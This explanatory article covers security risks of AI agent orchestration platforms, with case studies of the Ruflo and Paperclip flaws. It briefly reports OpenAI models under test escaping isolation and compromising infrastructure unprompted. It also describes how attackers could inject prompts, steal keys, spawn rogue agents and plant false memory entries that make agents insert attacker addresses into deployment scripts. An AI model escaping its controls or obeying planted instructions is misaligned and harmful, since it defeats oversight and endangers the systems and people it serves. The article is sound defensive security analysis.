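# Security risks of AI agent orchestration platforms and how they scale with agent permissions

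## How agent orchestration platforms work and what they hold

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a mail account, a database or a command line. An agent orchestration platform is software that creates agents, assigns their work, connects them to tools and stores what they need. Companies use these platforms to answer customers, chase invoices, write code and move data between services that have no direct connection. Some platforms are open-source programs that a company runs on its own servers, and others are hosted services that run many customers' agents at once.

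The security problem comes mostly from what the platform stores. A chat program that only answers questions holds little beyond the conversation, whereas an orchestration platform holds keys to every service its agents use. An attacker who takes over the platform gets much of the access the company gave its agents, all at once. The extent of that access depends on permissions, which define what an agent, a person or the platform itself may read, change, run or spend. Under the long-standing rule of least privilege, each person or program gets only the permissions its task requires. The rule is harder to follow with agents because nobody knows in advance exactly which tools an open-ended task will need.

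### One task from start to finish

The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work into five recurring stages: perceive, plan, act, reflect and learn. A working platform carries out these stages as a series of messages and database writes.

Suppose a finance manager asks the platform to send a reminder to every customer with an overdue invoice. The request goes to the control plane, where people configure agents, start them and give them tools. The control plane looks up the settings of a suitable agent: its standing instructions, the model it uses and the tools it may call. Then it starts the agent as a program.

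That program sends the model the instructions, the manager's request and a list of tools. Most models run on a provider's servers, so the program also sends a model key, a secret string that lets its holder use the provider's model at the owner's expense. A company with many applications may send their requests through a model gateway, a server that holds the keys and forwards the requests to many providers.

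The model returns text, which may include a request to use a tool, such as one that queries the accounts database. The program around the model reads the request, attaches the right credential and makes the call, because the model cannot open the database itself. For a service such as mail, the credential is often an access token, which lets one service act in another on a user's behalf within a stated scope. Many platforms connect their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Some, including Ruflo, also offer their own agents and memory to other programs through a tool interface.

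The list of overdue invoices goes back to the model with the next call, and the cycle repeats until the model makes no further requests. The agent may delegate part of the job to another agent, such as one with permission to send mail. At the end, the manager gets a report and the platform saves a record of the run. Some details of the run may also go into agent memory, the stored notes and learned patterns that agents consult in later tasks.

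The workflow builder n8n is a good place to see the machinery underneath. Its users join steps together on a canvas, and a step can be an AI agent. n8n's *Enable queue mode* sets out the arrangement for heavy loads:

1. A main instance receives the trigger, such as a timer or a message from another service, and creates a job without running it.
2. The main instance puts the job's number in a queue.
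3. The next free worker, a separate copy of n8n, takes the number and fetches the workflow from the database.
4. The worker runs the workflow, writes the results to the database and reports to the queue that it has finished.
5. The queue notifies the main instance.

Every worker needs the main instance's encryption key to read the credentials in the database. So each worker added for speed is another machine that can decrypt all of them.

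### What the platform holds

Each step of the invoice task depends on something that the platform had to keep ready.

| What the platform holds | What it is for | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Model keys | Calls to AI models | Anyone who copies a key can run models at the owner's expense |
| Access tokens and passwords | Work in mail, storage, code and payment services | An intruder, or a colleague who can edit workflows, can act in those services as the owner |
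| Conversation history and run records | Continuing a task and tracing faults | Anyone with read access can search them for customer data and for secrets that people typed in |
| Agent memory | Carrying notes from one task to the next | Anyone who can get text into it, perhaps only by writing a document that an agent summarises, can influence later tasks |
| Agent settings | Fixing each agent's instructions, model and tools | Anyone who can edit them can redirect an agent that keeps its name and permissions |
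| The right to start programs | Running agents and their tools | An intruder who obtains it can run commands on the platform's machine |

When the last of these happens over a network, it is called remote code execution, which means running commands of one's choice on someone else's machine. An attacker who can do this can usually get everything else in the table too, because the commands run with the platform's own permissions.

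Since 2023, n8n has by default saved a record of every successful, failed and manual run, with a default limit of 10,000, according to its *v1.0 Migration guide*. It deletes older records by default, but an owner who never changes the settings may still have recent customer correspondence in the database because agents handled it.

Tampering can also be harder to detect than theft. The theft of a model key may show up on the owner's bill, and the owner can cancel the key. If an attacker changes a line in an agent's settings or memory, nothing goes missing, and the agent keeps using permissions that someone legitimately gave it.

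### Why credentials and running workflows share a process

n8n does encrypt its stored credentials. As n8n's *Set a custom encryption key* explains, the program creates a random key on first launch and encrypts each credential before saving it to the database. An owner can instead supply a key through an environment variable, a setting passed to a running program, which many systems use to hold secrets. A thief who copies only the database gets unreadable data. A thief who has the key as well can read every credential in it.

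According to n8n's *Rotate encryption keys*, newer versions have two layers of keys. A data key encrypts the credentials, and the instance key, set when the owner installs n8n, encrypts the data key. The owner can replace the data key at any time, but n8n has no command for changing the instance key on an existing database. If an attacker obtains the instance key, the owner must set up a new instance with a new database and move the workflows and credentials across. The owner must then replace each credential at the service that issued it, because the old instance key can still be used to decrypt the credentials in any old copy of the database.

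This kind of encryption protects data in storage, but a workflow that posts a message to Slack needs the decrypted token when it posts. Some program has to decrypt it, and the simplest choice is the one that runs the workflow. *Weird Machine Compositors* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes this as the common pattern among orchestration platforms, with the credential store, the running workflows and the engine that evaluates users' formulas all in a single process or trust domain. A process is a running program with its own working memory, and code that can run unrestricted inside a process can generally read whatever the process can. The paper places n8n in this group, along with Apache Airflow, which schedules data pipelines, and Retool, which companies use to build internal applications. Zapier, another automation service, runs its users' code separately on Amazon's cloud, though code from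 the same account shares a space there. The pattern matters partly because n8n is so widely used, by more than 230,000 organisations according to the paper.

Before version 1.0, n8n let owners run each workflow in its own process. n8n retired that option because it had "increased code complexity while offering marginal benefits", and because workflows start much faster in the main process. The only drawback mentioned in n8n's guide to the release is that a workflow that runs out of memory might now crash the whole application. The guide does not discuss credentials, though separate processes would probably not have protected them by themselves, since each process would still have needed a way to decrypt them.

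User-written scripts are a harder case because the platform's makers cannot know what the scripts will do. Since version 2.0, n8n has by default run these scripts in separate programs called task runners, according to its *v2.0 breaking changes*. How much this helps depends on the mode. In internal mode, n8n launches the runner on the same machine under the same system user, so code that escapes the runner's sandbox (its restricted environment) has the same access as n8n itself. n8n's *Set up task runners* calls this mode "insecure by design". In external mode, the runner has its own container, with files and processes separate from those of the main program.

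Internal mode is nevertheless the default. n8n recommends external mode for production and has deprecated internal mode from version 3.0, which was still in early access in late 2026. It accepts skipping external mode to save on hosting only for isolated instances with trusted or mock data. On other instances, n8n warns, anyone who can edit a workflow could potentially read the database, the encryption key and the stored credentials. A junior employee allowed to edit one workflow could then use every account their employer had connected.

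### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

An attacker can sometimes misdirect an agent without breaking into the platform, by writing text that the model will treat as an instruction. This is called prompt injection, and it works because a model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and can mistake one for the other. In the indirect form, the attacker's text is in a web page, email or document that the agent reads during its ordinary work. Qi and colleagues cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, through which a specially written email could have exposed sensitive data without any action by the user. Microsoft has patched the flaw. Qi and colleagues also point out that prompt injection against a plain chatbot produces misleading text, while against an agent with tools it can lead to unauthorised commands or leaked data.

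The underlying problem is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates users' code, let users name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the bills, because it had permission to write there even though the user did not.

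Hardy argues that no single line of the compiler was at fault. The code was correct when its author wrote it and became wrong when the staff added the extra permission. The problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks a permission gets the program to use its own permission for them.

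Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon turned out to need more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities instead. A capability is an object that both identifies a resource and authorises its use. The user gives the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler writes there. A user without a capability for the billing file cannot direct the compiler to write to it.

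The finance manager's agent is in much the same position as the compiler, because it uses the company's tokens and reads emails from customers and strangers. Part of Hardy's remedy still applies, since a platform can give an agent a token for one mailbox instead of the whole mail system. The rest is harder to apply. Tymshare's compiler wrote its statistics and its debugging output at different points in the code, so a programmer could attach a different authority to each, but a model takes in everything as text, and nothing in the text reliably marks whose authority a sentence carries.

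A rogue agent is one that an attacker has created, or has redirected by prompt injection or by changing its settings. Agents can also do harm without an attacker. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models under test got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, through actions "that no human directed". The two problems need partly different remedies. Requiring a login at the control point keeps strangers from creating agents, but it does not stop harm by an agent that is already running with permissions. Limiting permissions helps in both cases, to the extent that the agent cannot get around the limits.

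### Reach

Reach is everything an attacker can read, change, run or spend after one compromise. Engineers often call it the blast radius. A little notation makes it easier to see what enlarges it.

Let $P(a)$ be the set of permissions that agent $a$ holds itself, where each permission pairs an action with a resource, such as "read the invoice table". Let $D(a)$ be the set of agents to which $a$ can delegate work, directly or through a chain of other agents. The reach of agent $a$ is then

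$$R(a) = P(a) \cup \bigcup_{b \in D(a)} P(b)$$

An agent's reach includes its own permissions and those of every agent it can call. If the invoice agent can only read invoices but can ask the mail agent to send messages, an attacker who redirects the invoice agent may be able to do both. Giving the mail agent a new permission also extends the reach of every agent that can call it, even if those agents' own settings haven't changed.

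For a whole platform with a set of agents $A$, where $P_0$ stands for the permissions of the platform itself,

$$R_{\text{platform}} = P_0 \cup \bigcup_{a \in A} R(a)$$

The term $P_0$ is easy to overlook. It covers the right to start programs, create agents and give them tools, as well as every stored credential, even one that no agent has used for a year. If code escapes from a single workflow into the shared process that holds the encryption key, the attacker's access expands from $R(a)$ for that one agent to include $P_0$ and, in practice, the whole of $R_{\text{platform}}$.

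Both formulas give an upper limit, and the actual damage will be smaller if an agent refuses a delegated request or a person has to approve it. The sets also depend on decisions made outside the platform, since the service that issues an access token determines its scope. They can also grow without anyone deciding to grant a particular permission. For example, n8n's *v3.0 Breaking changes* lists several stronger security defaults, but also the removal of an Enterprise edition setting that controlled access to external secrets (credentials kept in a separate store). After the upgrade, every project editor gets that access within their projects unless the owner has first created narrower roles.

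### What a severity score measures

Public reports of software flaws usually include a CVE number, which identifies the flaw, and a Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score, which rates its severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security response teams, maintains CVSS, and *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) is the current specification. The base score combines how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw with how much harm would follow. It assumes a reasonable worst case across the places where people run the software, so it does not account for what one company's agents are permitted to do.

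A flaw in n8n's task runner shows that a severity score doesn't reflect how a platform is deployed or what credentials it holds. OSV's *CVE-2026-27495* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, gives the flaw a score of 9.4. Someone with permission to create or change workflows could have used it to run code outside the sandbox. With an internal runner, the attacker could fully compromise the machine that runs n8n. With an external runner, the attacker might gain access to the runner's other tasks. The score is the same for both deployments and for a test instance with no credentials.

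CVSS includes a rating for damage to other systems, and this flaw has the highest one. But whoever assigns the base score sets that rating without knowing any particular customer's permissions. It is up to customers to adjust it, using optional environmental metrics. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* gives the example of a network device with a base score of 9.3. The score falls to 8.7 if the device is behind a firewall, and to 8.6 if people can reach it only from its own console. Similarly, the owner of a platform whose agents can access very little could lower the rating for harm to other systems. However, the scale stops at 10, so it has little room to distinguish a platform with ten powerful credentials from one with a thousand.

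Few published scores include any such adjustment. NVD, the US government's National Vulnerability Database, provides only the base metrics. A high base score also doesn't mean that anyone has used the flaw against real victims. Unless someone enters threat information, the score is calculated as if an attacker already had a working exploit. FIRST estimates that only three to five per cent of flaws with CVE numbers have known exploits.

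## Ruflo: an open interface to agents, keys and memory

Ruflo, an open-source orchestration platform for coding agents, had a flaw that scored 10.0, the maximum on the CVSS scale. In one of the standard ways of installing Ruflo, the control point accepted instructions without a login from anyone who could connect to it. An attacker could then run commands, use model keys, start agents and write to memory with little further effort, because these are all normal functions of the platform.

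### What Ruflo coordinates

Ruflo, formerly Claude Flow, adds a layer of coordination to Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. A GitHub page by its maintainer, Reuven Cohen, dates the project's first commit to 2 June 2025. In May 2026 Ruflo's README listed more than 60 specialised agents for jobs such as writing, testing and reviewing code. The agents work in groups called swarms and share a memory. In one common arrangement, a lead agent splits up a task, hands the parts to workers and checks what they produce, and agents can start helpers of their own.

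Ruflo can switch to another model provider if one is unavailable or too expensive. This adds a security risk, because an owner who wants to use several commercial providers has to give the platform a key for each.

Ruflo grew quickly. SecurityWeek's *Critical Ruflo Flaw Lets Attackers Spawn Rogue AI Swarms* reports more than 67,000 GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. *RufRoot* (Callahan, 2026), named after the flaw, reports about 10 million downloads and a million active users.

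Those figures are a poor measure of how many people were at risk, because people can install Ruflo in several ways. *Ruflo v3.32.22* (Shah, 2026) describes a plugin that only adds commands to Claude Code, and a fuller installation with 98 agents and a background program. The flaw was in a separate package, a web chat with its own database that people run on their own servers. NVD's *CVE-2026-59726 Detail* (2026) places it in the default settings for running that package in Docker, which packs programs into containers. According to Callahan, people commonly set Ruflo up this way, by copying the project, adding their model keys and starting everything with one command.

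### The bridge and the missing login

When an agent in this installation needs a tool, the request goes to a server called the MCP bridge, which carries it out. The bridge offered 233 tools, including tools for running shell commands, working with databases, managing agents and storing memories. SecurityWeek quotes Noma Labs, the Noma Security research team that found the flaw, as describing the bridge as "the single point through which every agent action flows". Whoever controls the bridge has most of $P_0$, the permissions of the platform itself.

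The bridge required no password or token and had no list of permitted addresses, so it did not check who was sending a request. Ruflo's default settings also made both the bridge and the conversation database listen on every network interface, which opened them to every network the machine had joined. The missing login would be a much smaller risk if the bridge accepted connections only from the machine it runs on, an arrangement called loopback.

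Firewalls and the way the owner had divided up the network still determined whether a stranger on the internet could reach them. Mote makes this point in *RufRoot Exposed the Hidden AI Agent Attack Surface* and suggests that the defaults arose because developers open services widely to make a demonstration work at the first attempt, and leave the security settings for later. Mote writes for Synack, which sells security testing, but the explanation fits other parts of the project. Ruflo's README suggested, as an optional step "for faster setup", that users stop Claude Code from asking for permission before acting. The same page advertised protection against prompt injection, blocking of command injection and safe handling of credentials.

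Those protections were mostly irrelevant here because an attacker did not have to deceive a model. MITRE's *Ruflo* (2026), the official CVE record, lists three weaknesses: missing authentication, command injection, and a policy that let web pages from untrusted sites communicate with the server. The record rates the flaw as easy to exploit over a network, without an account or any action by a user.

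### Commands, keys and conversations

Noma demonstrated the consequences by attacking its own test system, a default installation of Ruflo on a server rented from Amazon. Everything the researchers took from it belonged to them.

They could run commands inside the bridge's container because one of the 233 tools is for running commands. Coding agents need such a tool to run tests and install software. Ruflo had a list of forbidden commands, but according to Callahan it applied the list only in its autopilot mode, not to requests sent straight to the bridge. The commands ran as an ordinary user rather than an administrator, but this gave little protection because that user could already reach the valuable things in the container. The container itself was more of a limit, since none of the eight steps Callahan lists in Noma's demonstration is an escape to the server underneath.

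Ruflo passed its model keys to the container as environment variables, which a command running in the bridge could read. Noma obtained keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models. n8n encrypts its stored credentials, though that gives little protection once an attacker's code is running in the same process. Unless the provider restricts where a key can be used, a thief who has copied it can use it from other computers without further access to Ruflo, or resell the access, until the owner cancels the key.

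Ruflo stored conversations in MongoDB, a separate database program, which it had set up without a password. Cyber Security News' *Critical Ruflo MCP Bridge Flaw Lets Attackers Execute Arbitrary Commands* reports that an intruder could take users' chats, the standing instructions given to models, and metadata about the system's operation. The default settings also opened the database to the network, so requiring a login only on the bridge would not have protected the chats.

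The value of these three gains depends on what the owner had put into the platform, although the flaw scores 10.0 regardless. A hobbyist with one prepaid key and a week of test chats would lose a little money. A company with keys for four providers, no spending limits and a year of engineers' conversations could lose far more, and those conversations might contain passwords.

### Agents at the victim's expense

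Noma also used the stolen keys to start its own swarms on the victim's platform, through the bridge's tools for managing agents. Creating an agent is an ordinary request on an orchestration platform, and the bridge handled a stranger's request the same way as the owner's.

An attacker who already has the keys and can run commands might seem to gain little from this. In terms of permissions, that is roughly right. A rogue agent $a'$ can receive only what the platform has to give, so

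$$R(a') \subseteq R_{\text{platform}}$$

and the attacker's reach, taken as a set of permissions, does not grow. The difference is in how much the attacker can do with it. Ruflo can coordinate up to 100 agents on a shared task, according to SecurityWeek, so one intruder could have many agents working at once, each with tools, on a server that someone else pays for. The model calls also go on the victim's bill, up to any spending limit that the owner has set with the provider.

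Such agents would be hard for a model provider to recognise, because their requests come from the customer's usual server and use the customer's own key, as legitimate agents' requests do. The customer could more easily notice them, from an unexpected bill or from agents that nobody remembers starting. Unfamiliar agents are a less reliable sign in Ruflo, though, because its agents routinely start helpers without human approval.

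### False entries in agent memory

The last gain was the ability to write to AgentDB, where Ruflo keeps its agents' memory. The README of Ruflo describes the cycle for agents that work with Codex:

1. Before starting a task, the agent searches the memory for similar tasks.
2. Ruflo represents each text as a list of 384 numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers, and gives each stored pattern a score from 0 to 1 for how well it matches.
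3. The agent uses a pattern that scores above 0.7 and adapts one that scores between 0.5 and 0.7.
4. After a successful task, the agent stores what worked.

The score measures whether an entry is relevant, not whether it is true or who wrote it. If someone plants a false rule about one kind of task, the search will tend to return it whenever a user asks for that kind of task.

In Noma's example, the researchers stored a false company policy that looked like a requirement of SOC 2, a common audit standard for how service companies protect customers' data. The entry instructed the model to include an attacker-controlled web address in every deployment script it wrote. These scripts install and start software on servers, so if an engineer ran one without noticing the address, the effects could reach machines that Ruflo had no permission to touch. The formula for reach leaves this out because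 it covers only what the platform and its agents may do themselves, not what people do with their output.

This resembles indirect prompt injection, except that the attacker does not have to get an agent to read a particular email or web page. The platform repeatedly supplies the memory entry to agents, for every user who shares the store. The demonstration shows that an intruder could write to the memory. It is weaker evidence about how reliably such an entry changes later work, because Callahan does not say how often the model obeyed the false policy.

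### What the fix changed

Noma reported the flaw on 30 June 2026, and within hours Cohen merged a fix, which is included in version 3.16.3. The project published a security advisory on 1 July, and the CVE entry followed on 9 July. Noma withheld its detailed account until 29 July, which gave owners about four weeks to update. Shah counted 1,597 releases by 27 July, when the latest was 3.32.22.

Some of the changes restrict who can connect. The bridge now listens only on loopback by default. If the owner opens it to other machines without setting an access token, it does not run. The program compares tokens in constant time, so an attacker cannot guess a token piece by piece from small differences in delay. MongoDB requires a login, and only web pages from approved sites can communicate with the bridge.

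Other changes limit what an intruder could do once inside. The tool that runs shell commands is now off by default, and the container's file system is read-only except for temporary storage. The project also added automatic tests that fail if someone restores the old defaults, a sensible precaution for software that has averaged nearly four releases a day.

Callahan and Mote say the token is required when the owner opens the bridge to other machines, while Cyber Security News says it is always required. If Callahan and Mote are right, a default installation still lets any program that can connect from the same machine use the bridge without a token. None of the three published accounts mentions moving the model keys out of the environment variables or giving different callers different sets of tools. Turning the shell tool back on, as coding work may well require, would also restore much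 of what an intruder with a stolen token could do.

### Why an update is not enough

An update replaces the program, but stolen keys still work afterward because the provider decides whether a key is valid and doesn't know which version of Ruflo its customer runs. The agents' memory also survives by design. Ruflo's agents are meant to learn from experience, so erasing their memory would destroy part of what people installed it for. Mote reports that the project's advisory warns, "A patched redeploy alone does NOT undo poisoning."

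| What an intruder may have taken or changed | After the update alone | What the owner still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Access through the bridge | Closed, if the new defaults are in force | Check that no older setting still opens the bridge or the database |
| Model keys | Still valid | Cancel them with each provider and issue new ones |
| Conversations | The intruder keeps any copies | Check the database for changes, and replace any password or key that appears in a chat |
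| Agents running elsewhere on the stolen keys | Still able to run | Cancel the keys and go through the bills |
| Memory entries | Still in use | Find and delete the false ones, or restore a copy from before the intrusion |
| Files and start-up scripts in the container | May still be there | Rebuild the container from a clean image |

If an owner issues new keys before closing the old bridge, the intruder can copy those too.

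Cleaning the memory is the hardest of these jobs. SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* (2026) calls such tampering "a new class of risk". The risk is only partly new, because changes to any database can outlast a software update, and administrators have long had to look for accounts that intruders left behind. But an unauthorised account is usually recognisable once found, whereas a false memory entry may be an ordinary sentence about company policy. Mote warns that the system may also have summarised the entry, copied it or merged it into other patterns before anyone starts to look. The entry may not fade with time either. According to Ruflo's README, the system gives more weight to patterns that prove useful and less to those that nobody uses, so a false entry on a common subject could persist.

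Restoring an earlier copy avoids the search but loses whatever the agents have learned since. The owner must also have such a copy and know when the intrusion began. Noma's demonstration included removing traces of the attack, so the machine's records may not show when it began. Mote would prefer a clean rebuild in that situation but doesn't think companies can rebuild a whole system each time they have doubts. Mote argues that platforms should record where each memory came from and let owners undo changes. With such records, an owner could delete everything written through the bridge while it was exposed, without judging each sentence.

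### Whether attackers used the flaw

There is no public evidence that attackers exploited the flaw. In the CVE record, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists exploitation as "none", but judges that attackers could automate an attack and gain total control of the vulnerable software. CISA made that assessment on 9 July, almost three weeks before Noma published its details, so it doesn't cover what happened once the method was widely known. Action1's *CVE-2026-59726*, an undated page from a company that sells update-management software, states that nobody has reported a verified case of real-world exploitation.

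That is only weak reassurance. Ruflo's users run this package on their own servers, so no single company has records that would show a wave of attacks.

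## Paperclip: agent settings that run as commands

Paperclip is another open-source orchestration platform that people run on their own servers. Unlike Ruflo's bridge, it had a login, but by default anyone who could connect could create an account and then run commands on the server. This flaw also scored 10.0. The cause, less obvious than Ruflo's, was that Paperclip treated an agent's settings as data, although some of those settings are commands.

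### Companies staffed by agents

Paperclip advertises "orchestration for zero-human companies". The owner sets a goal, "hires" agents as chief executive, engineers or marketers, gives them budgets, approves the chief executive's strategy and follows the work on a dashboard. The agents can come from any provider.

One installation, or instance, can host several companies, each with its own agents, tasks and settings. The company is also a security boundary, because its members and agents should not have access to another company. An owner can build a company from scratch or import one from a bundle of files that defines its agents.

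Each agent also needs an adapter, which connects it to whatever runs it. One of the built-in adapters, the process adapter, is designed to start a command on the machine that hosts Paperclip. The agent's settings determine which command it starts.

### Why some settings are code

Layani (2026), in *Breaking the Paperclip*, compares an importable company to a Dockerfile, the text file from which Docker builds a container. Both look like lists of settings but determine which programs run and with what access. Layani works for Oasis Security, which found the flaws and sells software for managing what agents can access. In a longer technical report with the same title, Layani concludes that anyone who can add an agent with such an adapter and start it can run code with the permissions of the Paperclip server.

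This adds something to the earlier formula for reach. Let $e$ be the permission to edit an agent's settings and start it, on a platform where those settings can name a command. Then for any person or agent $x$,

$$e \in P(x) \;\Rightarrow\; P_0 \subseteq R(x)$$

where $P_0$ is, as before, the permissions of the platform itself. On paper $e$ is a modest administrative permission, but in practice it includes everything the server can do.

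The rule doesn't apply to every setting. An agent's name or monthly budget is only data. Its standing instructions are an intermediate case, because someone who rewrites them can redirect the agent, but only within its permissions and only if the model complies. A command runs exactly as written, and an agent that consists of a command and the process adapter may have no AI model that could refuse it.

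### A key that new users approved for themselves

On a shared server, Paperclip normally runs in "authenticated mode", where people sign in and their identity determines what they may do. By default, anyone could register, and Paperclip did not check that the email address was real. This mattered because new accounts had more than minimal permissions.

Paperclip also issued long-lasting keys for managing companies from a command-line program. Each request for a key needed approval, but the person who made the request could approve it themselves, so a stranger could obtain what Paperclip calls board-level access.

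Paperclip let only instance administrators create a company directly, but anyone with board-level access could import one. An import also creates a company, and it can include agents whose settings name commands. Paperclip automatically made the importer a member of the new company, so its next check on who may start the company's agents worked as intended and still let an outsider start them. This combination is CVE-2026-41679, the flaw with the score of 10.0.

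Layani attributes the flaw to treating an import as moving data when it was really installing software. Paperclip's developers had recognised that creating a company was a sensitive operation and had protected it properly, but an import could also create a company and had a weaker check, so the protection could be bypassed.

The server had a similar flaw in how it handled agents' own keys. *GHSA-47wq-cj9q-wpmp* (2026), an entry in GitLab's database of software flaws, describes a check that confirmed a user had a board-type account but not that the user belonged to the agent's company. A newly registered user who belonged to no company could therefore issue a key for any agent in any company on the instance. An attacker could gain the permissions of every agent there, even without running a command on the server.

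### Routes that nobody had guarded

Oasis's second finding, scored 8.3, concerns routes, the parts of a server program that each answer one kind of request. In authenticated mode, Paperclip marked a request without a login as coming from nobody and passed it on instead of rejecting it. Each route then had to make its own check, and some routes had none.

According to Layani, a caller who knew the identifier of an agent's run could read the tasks linked to it, whichever company it belonged to. Strangers could also read the documentation that Paperclip gives its agents and find out the server's version and mode, which is mainly useful for preparing an attack. Denis Calderone, chief technology officer at the security firm Suzu Labs, told SC Media that the finding was worth patching, "but not in the same class as the other two". His assessment may be slightly too mild, because GitLab's *GHSA-xfqj-r5qw-8g4j*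 (2026) adds that some unguarded routes let callers change data as well as read it.

Layani recommends the opposite default, requiring a login on every route except a short list of public ones. Developers will forget a line either way, but a legitimate user who is wrongly refused gets an error and complains. When the server accepts requests by default, everything appears to work, and the first person to notice the mistake may be an attacker.

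### Trust in the local machine

Ruflo's developers responded to their flaw by making the bridge accept connections only from its own machine. Paperclip's local mode, the default for developers who run it on their own computers, already worked that way. It required no login and treated every request as coming from an administrator, on the assumption that only the developer's own software could connect.

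A web browser is also local software, and it runs code from websites the user may have no reason to trust. Browsers limit the danger by keeping each site's code away from other sites' data, but they tell sites apart largely by name. The owner of a name controls which machine it points to through the Domain Name System (DNS). In an attack called DNS rebinding, the attacker first points a name to their own server and later to the visitor's computer. The browser still treats the name as the same site, so the page can communicate with a program on the visitor's machine.

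These requests still carried the attacker's site name, so Paperclip could have rejected them, but in local mode it did not check the name. In Oasis's demonstration, a web page used this gap to import and start an agent, whose command ran with the developer's permissions. The score was 9.6 rather than 10.0, probably because the developer had to open the page.

An MCP toolkit for the Ruby programming language also failed to check the site name on incoming requests, according to an entry published on 30 July 2026 by GCVE, a public database of software flaws. Calderone advises making local mode require a login as well as check names. A login would be slightly less convenient for developers, but it would also protect against unwelcome local programs other than browsers.

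### From one agent's key to the host

GitLab's *CVE-2026-41208* (2026) describes a flaw that an agent could exploit, whereas in the cases so far the attacker starts as an outsider. Each agent identifies itself to Paperclip with a key, and Paperclip let agents update their own settings. One setting held a command that the server ran when it prepared the agent's workspace. A rogue agent, or anyone with a single agent's key, could therefore run commands on the host.

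Following the rule of least privilege would not have protected an administrator here. Suppose an agent's permissions $P(a)$ allow it only to read one folder, post to one chat channel, and edit its own settings. The list is short, but the right to edit its settings gives the agent $e$, so its reach includes $P_0$.

GitLab gives the flaw a score of 8.8, which looks low next to the others. This is mainly because the assessors judged that the damage does not extend beyond the security boundary of the vulnerable component. Under the older version of CVSS used here, the opposite judgement would raise the score to 9.9 with everything else unchanged. The same entry describes the flaw as breaking the intended boundary between the agent and the host, which seems to support the higher score.

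GitLab's *GHSA-3pw3-v88x-xj24* (2026) reports a related flaw in Paperclip. An agent could change the setting that specified which file held an agent's instructions to any location, so anyone with an agent's key could read files on the host. GitLab's *GHSA-w8hx-hqjv-vjcq* (2026) reports that another flaw let any agent run commands on the server and so read the server's environment variables, including API keys, database passwords and the secrets used to sign login tokens.

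As with Paperclip, a small edit permission on Google's AI platform has led to much larger ones. *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) reported that researchers needed just one edit permission to create a rogue agent on the platform, and that one compromised agent could take over all the others in its project.

### What a server and a laptop put at risk

A command that runs through Paperclip has the permissions of the account that started Paperclip. On a server this is usually a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. According to Layani, the account might give access to application data, source code, credentials stored on the machine, secrets passed to agents, and internal services that the server can contact. If the instance hosts several companies, all of them are at risk.

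The company that runs the server can partly control the size of that list. Field Effect's *Technical details disclosed for a max-severity Paperclip vulnerability* (2026) advises applying least privilege to the service account and to the services connected to Paperclip. Because only Paperclip uses the account, the company can remove access Paperclip doesn't need without disrupting other work. This wouldn't have prevented the attack, but it would have given the attacker less access.

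On a laptop, Paperclip runs under the developer's account and gets all of that account's access without anyone deciding to grant it. According to Calderone, developers' machines typically hold source code, API keys, cloud credentials and SSH keys, which open command-line sessions on other computers. An attacker with these might alter the software that the developer's company ships and so reach its customers (a supply chain compromise). The developer can't give up this access, because the rest of the job depends on it. A small trial on a laptop could therefore put more at risk than a large installation under a well-restricted service account. A developer can avoid much of this risk by running Paperclip in a container or virtual machine that holds none of these credentials.

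### Fixes and evidence of attacks

Version 2026.416.0 fixed the import flaw, the unguarded routes and the flaw in agents' own settings. Importing a new company now requires instance administrator rights, as creating one does, and importing into an existing company requires access to that company. The developers kept open registration because newcomers join that way, but a new account can no longer use an import to act as an administrator.

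The sources disagree about which version first fixed the local flaw. Layani's technical report and NVD's *CVE-2026-77087 Detail* (2026) list 0.3.1 as the first safe version, while Field Effect says 2026.416.0 fixes all three of Oasis's findings. 0.3.1 probably belongs to an older numbering system, in which case 2026.416.0 contains that fix too. The public record of the import flaw, GCVE's *CVE-2026-41679* (2026), has a more awkward conflict. Its description says that versions before 2026.416.0 are vulnerable, but its list of affected products stops at 2026.410.0, so an owner with a version between the two might wrongly conclude that it was safe.

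Owners had several months to update before Oasis published its full account in August, but attackers could have learned about the flaw earlier. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41679* (2026) dates the first advisory to 10 April, six days before the date Field Effect gives for the fix. In June the security company Rapid7 announced a ready-made module for the flaw for its testing toolkit, Metasploit. Security teams use Metasploit to test their own systems, but criminals can use it too.

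Unlike in Ruflo's case, there is some evidence of real attacks. The EU's network of national incident-response teams reported successful exploitation on 17 August 2026, according to GCVE's record. The report gives a confidence of 75 per cent, lists the type of exploitation as unknown and does not name any victims or attackers. Someone therefore probably used the flaw in a real attack, but there is no public information about what they took or what permissions the victim's agents had.

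### How far the vendors' conclusions hold

Darren Guccione, chief executive of Keeper Security, says the findings show "a systemic failure in how AI agent control planes handle identity boundaries", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands*. He adds that an attacker who controls an agent's settings can not only read data but also direct privileged actions in every system the agent touches. Layani concludes that companies cannot solve the problem by patching one agent tool at a time and need a common layer that governs identities and permissions across all of them.

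Guccione, Layani and Calderone all work for security vendors, and Oasis sells the kind of layer that Layani recommends. The flaws are a weak reason to buy one. Paperclip's developers fixed them with ordinary checks in their own code, and it is hard to see how an outside product would have stopped Paperclip from letting new users approve their own keys. Layani's argument is stronger for what happens after a break-in. When a rogue agent uses a valid token in a mail or code service, the service may receive only the token, with nothing to show who started the task or which agent is acting.

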